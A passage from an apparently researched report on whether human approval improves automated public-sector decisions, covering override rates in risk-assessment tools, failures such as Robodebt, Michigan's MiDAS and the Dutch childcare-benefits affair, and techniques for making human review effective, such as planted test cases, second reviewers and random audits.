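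Those explanations are believable, but the figure cannot confirm them. Nobody recorded which profiles were correct, and it is not obvious what a correct profile would have been, since the profiles described how much help someone needed, which could not be checked later. The figure also leaves out any influence clerks had on the answers entered. A clerk who thought a woman was heading for the wrong profile could word a question differently or record a doubtful answer in her favour, and the computer would then produce the profile the clerk wanted without an override appearing in the statistics.

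### Spain's police and prisons

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and the system assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the woman gets. Officers keep the system's level in about 95 per cent of cases. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported this figure in an external audit in 2022, and the New York Times attributed it to officials in 2024. It seems to come from the interior ministry, which runs VioGén, rather than from an independent count.

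The 95 per cent figure is even harder to interpret than Poland's because officers may raise the level but not lower it. An officer who thinks a level is too high has to leave it alone and is counted as agreeing. This limit is defensible, since an underestimate can lead to a woman's death while an overestimate mostly takes up police time. But it means the figure measures only how rarely officers ask for more protection than the system suggests.

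The New York Times reported a judicial review of 98 killings in which VioGén had rated 55 of the women as at negligible or low risk. These are terrible failures, but 55 in 98 is not the system's error rate, because the system puts a large share of all women in the lower levels and very few of them are killed. The review would be more informative about human approval if it recorded whether each officer doubted the risk level and what stopped the officer from raising it. The figures predate VioGén 2, which replaced the system in 2025.

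In Catalonia, prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will re-offend or break the conditions of their release. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with the result in 3.2 per cent of cases. Staff assess many of the items that go into the score, so they may agree with it partly because it reflects their own judgments.

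### Why the results differ

These studies differ in country, decade and method, so nobody can isolate a single cause, but four differences between the settings explain a good deal.

Officials did best when they had information that the software lacked. In Colorado, the designers left the current allegation out of the score, and the teams knew this. In Allegheny, the staff could read the correct records. The better bail judges also seem to have used additional facts. By contrast, a clerk who has only the answers she just typed into the computer has little reason to think she can improve on its result. This pattern fits the laboratory finding that people and software work best together when people are good at the task. It also suggests that an agency that feeds every available record into its model may leave the approving official with nothing to add.

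Workload probably matters too, though none of these studies varied it deliberately. The Colorado teams had several people to look up records and take notes, and they spent at least 15 minutes on a quarter of their cases. A short telephone call or a job-centre queue allows less time for checking. Capacity also limits what an override can achieve. Allegheny could investigate only about 45 per cent of reports, so following the tool's recommendation to investigate one family tended to mean not investigating another.

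An agency can more easily change what officials must do to reject a recommendation. Kentucky's judges could ignore recommendations freely, and over time many did. In Allegheny, where rejecting a mandatory flag took a supervisor's approval, investigations of the highest-risk cases rose sharply and stayed high. The UK Home Office's immigration enforcement software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends cases for officials to act on. Officials have to give a written explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and the Guardian reported in November 2024.

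Asking officials to explain why they override a recommendation is sensible, since a careless override can harm someone as much as a careless approval. But when only overrides require an explanation, busy officials have a reason to agree that has nothing to do with the case. If the Home Office reported that its staff accept nearly all recommendations, the figure would partly reflect their reluctance to write explanations. Requiring a sentence of explanation for either decision would remove this incentive, though it would also make the tool slower to use.

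Finally, officials think about who will take the blame. Albright studied Kentucky cases in which judges had the same kind of risk information, but only some cases came with a recommendation to be lenient. In borderline cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. *Who decides* (McKay 2025) notes that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation helps protect the judge from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the official system favoured release.

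That is almost the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the person takes the blame for the machine. Both can happen, because people decide whom to blame only after something goes wrong. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, also considers the worry that a score that misrepresents someone's risk can damage the reputation of the judge who relies on it. A judge may therefore see a recommendation as protection in one case and as a danger to their reputation in another.

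Electoral pressure can strongly affect whether judges follow recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon returned to their usual practice. Their lower override rate would have looked like better use of the algorithm during those few weeks, even though misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

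## Would human approval have prevented the known failures?

After a scandal over automated decisions, ministers tend to promise that a person will check every case. Whether that would have prevented the scandal depends on what went wrong. An official who reads the file might notice when software gets a single case wrong, for instance by matching a claimant with someone else's wages. But when the software correctly applies an unlawful or faulty rule, an official instructed to apply the same rule will reach the same wrong answer more slowly.

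To tell the two apart, it helps to ask whether a careful official who followed her instructions would have decided the case differently.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services started the scheme now known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since 2010-11. Software compared the income people had reported with tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records usually covered a longer period, often a whole year. If the recipient did not explain a difference, the software used income averaging, which divided the income in the tax records evenly among the fortnights they covered.

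Averaging works for someone with a steady wage and fails for many people whose income varies. Suppose, with invented numbers and a simplified benefit, that a student earns $1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. Her yearly income of $15,600 averages $600 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $150, the software calculates an overpayment of

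0.5 × ($600 − $150) × 13 = $2,925.

She owes nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences by hand and could ask employers for payslips. The scheme dropped most of this work and left recipients to find payslips that could be more than five years old.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, so the total depends on who counts as a victim. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died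 by suicide after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, a magazine for lawyers in New South Wales, the commission found no evidence that anyone told the Department of Human Services about this advice at the time. Neilson (2023), in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, recounts that in September 2017, when the scheme's legality was already in question, the lawyers at Social Services sought advice to justify averaging.

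An official reviewing each debt would probably have caught some mistakes, such as when the software counted one job twice because two records spelled the employer's name differently. But an official with instructions to treat averaged income as proof of a debt would have approved the student's $2,925, because the arithmetic is correct. Later internal legal advice relied on an even worse assumption, that if averaging produced a debt, the recipient must have failed to report a change in income. The commission called this "extraordinary", in a passage that Self-Employed Australia, a lobby group, reproduces. An official who shared the assumption would have had no reason to look further.

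Requiring an official to obtain payslips before approving a debt would have prevented most of the harm. But it would also have meant abandoning averaging, and the scheme was a budget measure whose savings depended largely on avoiding such work.

Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who did not have to follow the department's instructions, reviewed individual debts and rejected averaging in numerous cases. Their rulings helped only the recipients who had appealed, and the scheme continued. The department did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, about three years after heavy public criticism began, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that month.

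Human approval would at least have slowed the scheme down. According to press reports from the time, staff had handled about 20,000 cases a year, while the automated system handled about 20,000 a week. If an official had had to approve every case, far fewer people would have received an unlawful debt before the courts intervened.

### Michigan's fraud findings, with and without staff

Of these cases, only Michigan has a count of errors both with and without human involvement. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and assess penalties. Until August 2015 it let the software decide many cases alone. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and that the state reviewed some of them and found the system wrong in 93 per cent.

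This famous figure comes from an early stage of the review, when the state had examined 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017). The final results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers findings that claimants had not appealed:

| How the agency first handled the case | Fraud findings reviewed | Share reversed |
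|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Findings that involved an investigator were about half as likely to be wrong, which counts in favour of human approval. But the review still overturned around 9,900 of them.

The gap of 41 percentage points may overstate or understate what the investigators achieved, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and may have given them stronger or weaker ones. The agency also seems to have changed which cases it counted as involving staff, since it had put the number at about 28,000 a few months earlier.

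That earlier announcement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), is more useful because it explains why the agency reversed fraud findings. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases in which staff had been involved to some extent, and reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of the reversals, it had averaged a claimant's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that she had worked in weeks for which she reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging, which is nearly the same mistake as Robodebt's.

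The averaging rule therefore accounts for about 4,950 reversals, or 34 per cent of all cases reviewed. If those findings had been correct, the reversal rate would have been around 13 per cent. Most errors that remained after people became involved were ones those people had been expected to make.

The other reversals were mostly mistakes in single cases:

- In 15 per cent, the agency contacted the claimant and got information it had not had before.
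- In 7.5 per cent, the agency held information that had arrived after its decision.
- In 5 per cent, the claimant had not been overpaid at all, so there could be no fraud.

A diligent official could have prevented many of these failures by phoning the claimant or waiting for the post. The last group, about 340 cases, is harder to excuse, because somebody should have checked for an overpayment before making a finding of fraud.

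In the final review, most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. An official can ask about intent, but a mismatch between two databases cannot establish it, so the software was badly suited to deciding who had committed fraud, even when its data were right. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. According to The Contrarian, the state also paid $20 million, apparently to settle a lawsuit.

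Michigan's agency said that from August 2015 only trained staff made findings of fraud. In May 2016 Michigan Public reported that many people involved in the process doubted this, including the lawyer John Philo, who said the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases". In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions that came before them. Claimants tend to appeal doubtful decisions, and some of the appealed decisions may have dated from before the change, so this is not an error rate for the new process. But it suggests that requiring staff to decide had not made the agency's decisions reliable.

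### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks claims later. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* explains that the riskiest applications went to a member of staff for manual review, who received no information about why the score was high. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

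Much of the harm came after this point. If a parent could not account for part of the costs, perhaps because of a missing signature or a few hundred euros unpaid from her own share, the authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. Separately from the risk model, an anti-fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used childcare agencies it suspected.

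The all-or-nothing demands came from the authority's reading of the law. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, supported this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the same law allowed smaller demands. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

Requiring human approval would have changed little, since staff were already reviewing the cases the model selected. A better-informed reviewer might have cleared some parents sooner, but she could not have detected the discrimination from one file. She could also have seen that demanding €30,000 over a missing signature was absurd and still believed that the law required it, since the highest court agreed that it did.

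In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote a memo warning that it had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. Like the Australian lawyers of 2014, Palmen was examining how a group of people had been treated. An official who approves files one at a time has little opportunity to do that.

### South Africa's relief grant

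South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with little or no income. People apply online, and software checks their bank accounts and government databases. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that regulations from April 2022 often treated the software's decision as final.

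The bank check could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. The income limit was R624 a month, so one such deposit could disqualify her. In the longer version on allAfrica, Gaffley adds that the databases were outdated and full of errors, so they could show a job an applicant no longer had.

The government had estimated the grant's target group at about 18.3 million people. According to Gaffley, the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The eligibility rules also changed, so the drop is not a count of wrongful refusals. About 8 million people receive the grant now.

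Officials had no real part in either the first decision or the appeal. allAfrica's *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* reports that the High Court found that the appeals process repeated the same flawed checks. The applicants in the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign #PayTheGrants, put the rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases at 33 per cent and the rejection rate for appeals at 99 per cent. These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, but together they are what one would expect if an appeal only runs the same query again.

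Human approval looks more promising here than in the Dutch or Robodebt cases, at least for errors in the data. If a third of refusals really are wrong, officials who corrected only 40 per cent of them would reduce total errors as long as they overturned fewer than 20 per cent of the correct refusals. Even mediocre reviewers could probably manage this if they could ask an applicant about a deposit or accept a letter from a former employer.

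Officials could prevent these failures only if the regulations allowed it. An official told to count every deposit as income would have to refuse an applicant whose sister had lent her money for a funeral. Approval also doesn't help people who never manage to apply. Campaigners say about 14 per cent of people eligible for the SRD grant lack the internet access they need to apply online (SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal*).

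In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found that the exclusion of eligible people from the SRD grant was partly deliberate. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) reports his findings that the online-only application had an "ulterior purpose" and that the authorities had stayed within budget by using procedural barriers to keep out people who qualified. The regulations also limited payments to the amount in the budget. If Twala is right, accurate reviewers would have worked against the system's design, because each wrongful refusal they corrected would have used up more of a fixed sum. The government could have responded by tightening another test.

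Twala declared several of the regulations invalid, including those on bank and database checks. He also ordered the government to accept applications in person and to increase the grant and the income limit over time. The government appealed, arguing among other things that it "can't afford to do more" (Nemakonde (2026), *Sassa SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that a planned policy on permanent income support was waiting for the decision. The government has meanwhile extended the grant until March 2028 (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

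### Australia's aged-care tool

In Australian aged care, an official signs off every assessment result but generally cannot change it. Since November 2025 the Support at Home programme has funded care for older people at eight levels, worth from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then determines the level of funding and another the applicant's priority. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the tool's classification algorithm as rules-based, so its results do not come from unpredictable machine learning.

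The aged care minister, Sam Rae, defended the arrangement in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), saying that the assessor is always human, that the software only applies the Aged Care Rules, which have to be the same for everyone, and that a delegate then signs off on the result. But according to an internal email in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), delegates must classify people by the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe. Apart from a few predefined exceptions mentioned in Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, a delegate who thinks a result is wrong has to sign it anyway.

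In the lead-up to its 2024-25 budget, the government decided to remove assessors' power to override the tool, a Senate inquiry heard (The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*). Assessors had expected to have that power, according to HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

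A one-level error by Australia's aged care assessment tool can cost a person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 of care a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. Rae reported 800 requests for review in March 2026, and iTnews reported 834 in July. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports that requests had risen almost sixfold. These numbers indicate dissatisfaction but don't measure how often the tool is wrong, since some people who asked for a review may have been given the right level, and some who were given the wrong level may never have asked.

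The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably and that the tool would be a "technological black box" without more transparency. He also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt commission. One of these, on review and published business rules, is the basis for Australia's planned framework for automated decisions. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) notes that the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but these involved an earlier version.

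The Ombudsman wants Parliament to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

Opposition senator Anne Ruston proposed a bill that would restore the override, make assessment notices explain how the tool was used, and let people assessed since November 2025 seek a new assessment (HelloCare). *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the bill had passed the Senate by early July 2026 against the government's votes, while Rae promised his own solution. The bill stalled in August when the government moved to shut down debate (Aged Care Insite). *Senate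 Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* (Head Topics) reports that a Senate committee was calling for an immediate change to allow overrides in late November, so the bill had apparently still not become law.

Approval with real power would probably help more in this case than in the other four. The assessor has met the applicant, and the field studies suggest that officials do best when they have information the software lacks. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, the Ombudsman's report describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. An assessor who had seen how fast she was getting worse could have moved her up the queue.

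The government's concern about consistency is still legitimate. Two assessors might classify the same person differently, and nobody has measured whether their overrides would be more accurate than the tool. Overrides also cannot create places, and more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of care at the end of June, so moving one person up the queue makes others wait longer. And if the tool systematically gives too little weight to dementia, for example, overrides would help only the people whose assessor was willing to depart from it. Others with the same needs would go without until the department fixed the formula.

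### Wrong outputs and wrong rules

Each case contains some of both kinds of failure, in very different proportions.

| Case | Wrong outputs that a reviewer might catch | Faulty rules that a reviewer would repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | One job counted twice | Treating averaged income as proof of a debt |
| MiDAS | Fraud findings with no overpayment, or without the claimant's evidence | Averaging wages over a quarter |
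| Dutch childcare benefits | An honest claim with a high risk score | Reclaiming a year's benefit for a small fault; scoring people by citizenship |
| South African grant | A database showing a job that has ended | Counting any deposit as income |
| Australian aged care | A level too low for needs the assessor has seen | Any systematic undervaluing of a type of need |

The problems in the right-hand column caused most of the known harm in Robodebt and the Dutch affair. In Michigan, they caused most of the reversals for which the state gave reasons in cases that staff had handled. The proportions are unclear in South Africa because the 33 per cent figure does not separate bad data from bad rules. Nobody has measured either kind of problem in aged care.

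These five cases may make approval look worse than it is. If an official corrects a wrong output, no scandal or royal commission follows. A faulty rule affects thousands of people in the same way, so journalists and courts are more likely to notice it. Bad rules will therefore be more common in a list of famous failures than in government decisions generally.

Some officials would probably refuse to apply a rule they believed was unlawful, but a caseworker can't be expected to know that averaging breaches social security law when her department's own lawyers are defending it. The tribunal members who rejected averaging had legal authority and did not answer to the department, which mattered more than their being human.

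Faulty rules are easier to find before a system starts. Australia's government could have taken a few hundred old claims with complete payslips, calculated each debt both from the payslips and by averaging, and compared the results. Institutional oversight would require this kind of test. But Robodebt also shows that such oversight may not be enough, because the legal advice of November 2014 was correct and arrived before the scheme began, yet did not stop it. An oversight body would have made a difference only if it had seen the advice and had the power to stop the scheme.

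## Ways to make human review effective

Better human review can reduce wrong outputs, but it cannot fix an unlawful rule like Robodebt's. Agencies and researchers have tried many techniques, most of which take up officials' time, so it helps to know how much time a review needs before adding to it.

### The staffing sum

Suppose an agency handles 100,000 recommendations a year and allows an official ten minutes for each:

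100,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 16,700 hours.

If a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year, the agency needs about ten people. At thirty seconds per recommendation, the work takes about 830 hours, or half a year's work for one person.

Adults read ordinary prose at roughly 240 words a minute, so an official can read about 120 words in thirty seconds, which might cover the recommendation and a line or two of reasons. In ten minutes she can read about five pages if she does nothing else. A full investigation takes much longer. DWP agents each complete about one case review a day, and at that pace 100,000 reviews a year would take more than 400 agents.

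In all of these arrangements, an official signs every decision, so the signatures don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the cases. The time spent on each case is more useful. If half of an agency's refusals took less than a minute, the officials cannot have read those files. But a long time doesn't prove that a review was good, since an official may leave a file open while doing something else.

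### Counting what overrides achieve

An agency also needs to know whether its officials' overrides were right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, uses a helpful set of terms:

| | The software was right | The software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The official followed it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| The official overrode it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

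Suppose two teams each review 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each overrides 50. If 45 of the first team's overrides correct errors and the other 5 introduce new ones, 60 of its final decisions are wrong. If only 5 of the second team's overrides correct errors and the other 45 introduce new ones, 140 are wrong.

Even this table doesn't show whether the software changed anyone's mind. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, points out that agreement with the software doesn't show how its advice influenced people. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing each person's initial answer with the final one, and draws no conclusion about reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start. If an official's first answer matches the software's in 920 of 1,000 cases, only the other 80 show how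 she responds to its advice.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An agency can collect those first answers by hiding the software's recommendation until the official has read the file and recorded her own decision. She can then compare the two.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other prompts for reflection in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to answer before seeing its recommendation, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These three groups followed wrong recommendations less often than people who saw recommendations and explanations immediately. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which combining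 explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

Participants in Buçinca's experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an agency that chooses software by staff preference may pick a design that does less to prevent over-reliance. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped people who don't. A design that makes someone stop and think during one experiment may become routine by the thousandth case.

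Recording a first answer can also make people reluctant to change it. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. The technique does not eliminate automation bias either. In Kahn and colleagues' aircraft experiment, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and members of the public still switched to a wrong answer in 18 per cent of the trials with wrong advice.

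Typing the first answer might take a minute, which adds up to one full-time post at 100,000 cases a year. More importantly, the official has to do the whole job herself, so the software becomes a second opinion and saves little time. The extra work may be worthwhile for refusals, or for a random sample of cases to measure how officials use the software.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

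When software explains its recommendations, the explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so it may not help officials catch more mistakes, even though agencies often expect it to. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

Longer explanations from a language model may not help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people received recommendations while predicting strangers' incomes and whether defendants would re-offend. Changing how a language model's analysis of the recommendation was presented did not significantly affect their accuracy or how often they followed wrong recommendations.

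In some of the studies Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, showing people evidence against a recommendation increased their trust and made them spend longer on the recommendation, while in others it only added to their mental workload. Overloaded people tend either to follow the system automatically or to stop using it. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that experts can often judge a case from the raw data and get more from learning how the model works in general.

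A benefits agency would therefore do better to give officials reasons they can check. A caseworker told only that a claimant has an "irregular employment pattern" has to trust the software, but one told of "undeclared wages of £640 from a bakery in March" knows which payslip to look for.

Software can also display a confidence score with each prediction. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that these scores helped people judge when to trust a model, but that better-placed trust did not by itself make their decisions more accurate. To improve accuracy, people also need information that the model lacks.

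A single model's confidence can also mislead. In a university admissions experiment, Lee and colleagues trained two models that often disagreed, even though the only difference between them was slightly different past data. An officer who sees one score cannot tell when an equally good model would have produced another. An agency could run both models and alert officials when the results differ, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

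The software's uncertainty is probably most useful for deciding how much time officials should spend on each case. With the same ten staff, the agency in the staffing example could give 30 minutes to each of the 20,000 least certain cases and five minutes to each of the other 80,000. Officials might then rush through cases in which the software is wrong despite low uncertainty.

### Test cases with known errors

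Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A welfare agency could test its officials the same way by adding files with known errors to their queues.

Officials are likely to miss rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when they appeared in half the images and 30 per cent when they appeared in 1 per cent. Wolfe's group later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people find rare ones. These results suggest that test cases could keep officials alert as well as measure their performance, although reading a benefit claim differs from searching an image.

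The test should include correct recommendations, because otherwise an official who rejects everything would get a perfect score. It also needs enough cases to give a reliable result. If a team catches 20 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate is 40 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Five planted errors would be too few for a manager to judge a single caseworker responsibly.

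Reviewing 1,000 test cases at ten minutes each would take up a tenth of a full-time post. Writing realistic files would probably take more work, and someone has to make sure that no real claimant receives a refusal written for a test. Test cases also show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer can make results worse if either reviewer can override the software alone. In the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations, one reviewer who corrected 40 per cent of errors and overturned 3 per cent of correct outputs raised the number of errors from 500 to 585. If there are two such reviewers and either can override the software, they correct 64 per cent of its errors but also overturn almost 6 per cent of its correct outputs, which raises the total to about 741 errors. If both must agree to override, the total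 falls to about 429.

When officials review only refusals, which is where review did the most good in that example, the best rule is instead to let either official turn a refusal into a grant. If a wrongful refusal counts as five times as bad as a wrongful grant, total harm falls from 1,151 with one reviewer to about 840 with two.

These figures are right only if the two officials make mistakes independently, so they are too optimistic for colleagues with the same training. As with biometric matches, the second official should decide before seeing the first official's answer. At the agency with 100,000 recommendations, having a second official review every case would take ten more staff. If a fifth of its cases are refusals, having a second official review only those would take two more.

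### Random audits of approved cases

Complaints and appeals reveal the errors that officials approve only when someone notices and objects. In a random audit, an experienced official takes a sample of cases in which staff accepted the recommendation and decides each one again without seeing the original result. She should be able to phone the claimant or ask for documents, because she may repeat the original mistake if she has only the original file.

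If she checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the agency can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of approved cases are wrong, because

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At an hour per case, the audit takes less than a fifth of a full-time post. An audit this small directly corrects very few mistakes. If 2 per cent of 95,000 accepted recommendations were wrong, it would find about 6 of the 1,900 mistakes. But those 6 may have a common cause that the agency can fix for everyone.

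### Protecting staff who disagree

These techniques do little good if officials are afraid to override the software. The evidence comes mostly from field reports, such as Panoptykon's account of Polish clerks who worried about trouble with their supervisors. I know of no trial that isolates the effect of protecting staff, but the measures take few resources. A manager can stop setting targets for agreement with the software, ask for the same short explanation whether the official accepts or rejects a recommendation, and give credit for time spent on a difficult file.

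If officials record their own answers before seeing the software's recommendation, auditors can look for officials who repeatedly abandon answers that turn out to be right. Those records should go to the auditors and not to line managers, or officials may start recording whatever they think the software will recommend.

Reviewers who are protected from punishment should still get feedback on their decisions. Most of the bail judges Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and a judge who never learns how those decisions turn out has little chance to improve.

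### Software may grant, only a person may refuse

Under one-sided approval, software may grant an application but only a person may refuse it, as in DWP's system for Universal Credit advances. This protects claimants and saves staff time. If an agency receives 100,000 applications a year and software grants 60,000 of them, reviewing the rest at ten minutes each takes about four staff, instead of the ten needed to review them all.

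Canada's immigration department has used a version of this since 2018, when it began a pilot for visitor visa applications from China and India. In 2022 it extended the system to online applications from other countries. A model trained on past decisions sorts the applications. The system can find that someone with a routine application is eligible for a visa, but an officer still checks for other reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record. Officers decide the remaining applications in full. The system neither refuses applications nor recommends refusal. In 2022 the department said it was assessing routine applications 87 per cent faster.

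Quick automated approvals help travellers and free officers for harder cases. But if past officers favoured some kinds of applicant, a model trained on their decisions may approve those people quickly and leave otherwise similar applicants waiting.

Officers may also treat the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign. Suppose that 15 per cent of 10,000 applicants should be refused, and that software correctly approves 6,000 people. Of the 4,000 applications left for officers, 1,500, or 37.5 per cent, should then be refused. Officers are right to expect more refusals in this group, but most of these applicants still qualify. An agency can make officers less likely to assume the worst by mixing some routine applications into their queue, as DWP does with its control group for Universal Credit advances. This also lets the agency check whether officers would grant the applications that software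 approves.

### Medicare's WISeR model

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, began testing one-sided approval in January 2026. In six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model applies to 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can request approval in advance, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Private contractors use AI to help assess the requests.

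The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, wants software to approve treatment requests automatically wherever possible. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every "non-affirmation", a refusal to approve the treatment in advance. These clinicians work for the contractors, according to CMS's *WISeR provider fact sheet*.

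According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the contractors receive a share of what Medicare would have spent on the care they refuse, adjusted for the accuracy and speed of their decisions. They receive nothing for a refusal that is overturned, and at most one payment per patient for each treatment. They also bear the cost of reviewing requests doctors resubmit, which gives them a reason to decide correctly the first time. CMS audits their decisions and can remove a contractor that performs badly.

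These safeguards may be too weak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme. In September, EFF reported from those records that poor quality scores reduce a contractor's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. A contractor that loses 10 per cent of its payment for each refusal could make up the loss by refusing about 11 per cent more requests, unless CMS removed the contractor. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against the programme, reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

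Critics also doubt that the clinicians' review is much of a safeguard. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes their argument that busy clinicians often defer to AI. EFF adds that the review depends on clinicians having enough time and the authority to override a recommendation.

This is plausible, but automation bias may not be the main problem. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. If so, its clinicians do not receive a recommendation to refuse, although they may still draw conclusions when the software does not approve a request. They also work for a company that earns more when they refuse, and hiding the software's output would not change that.

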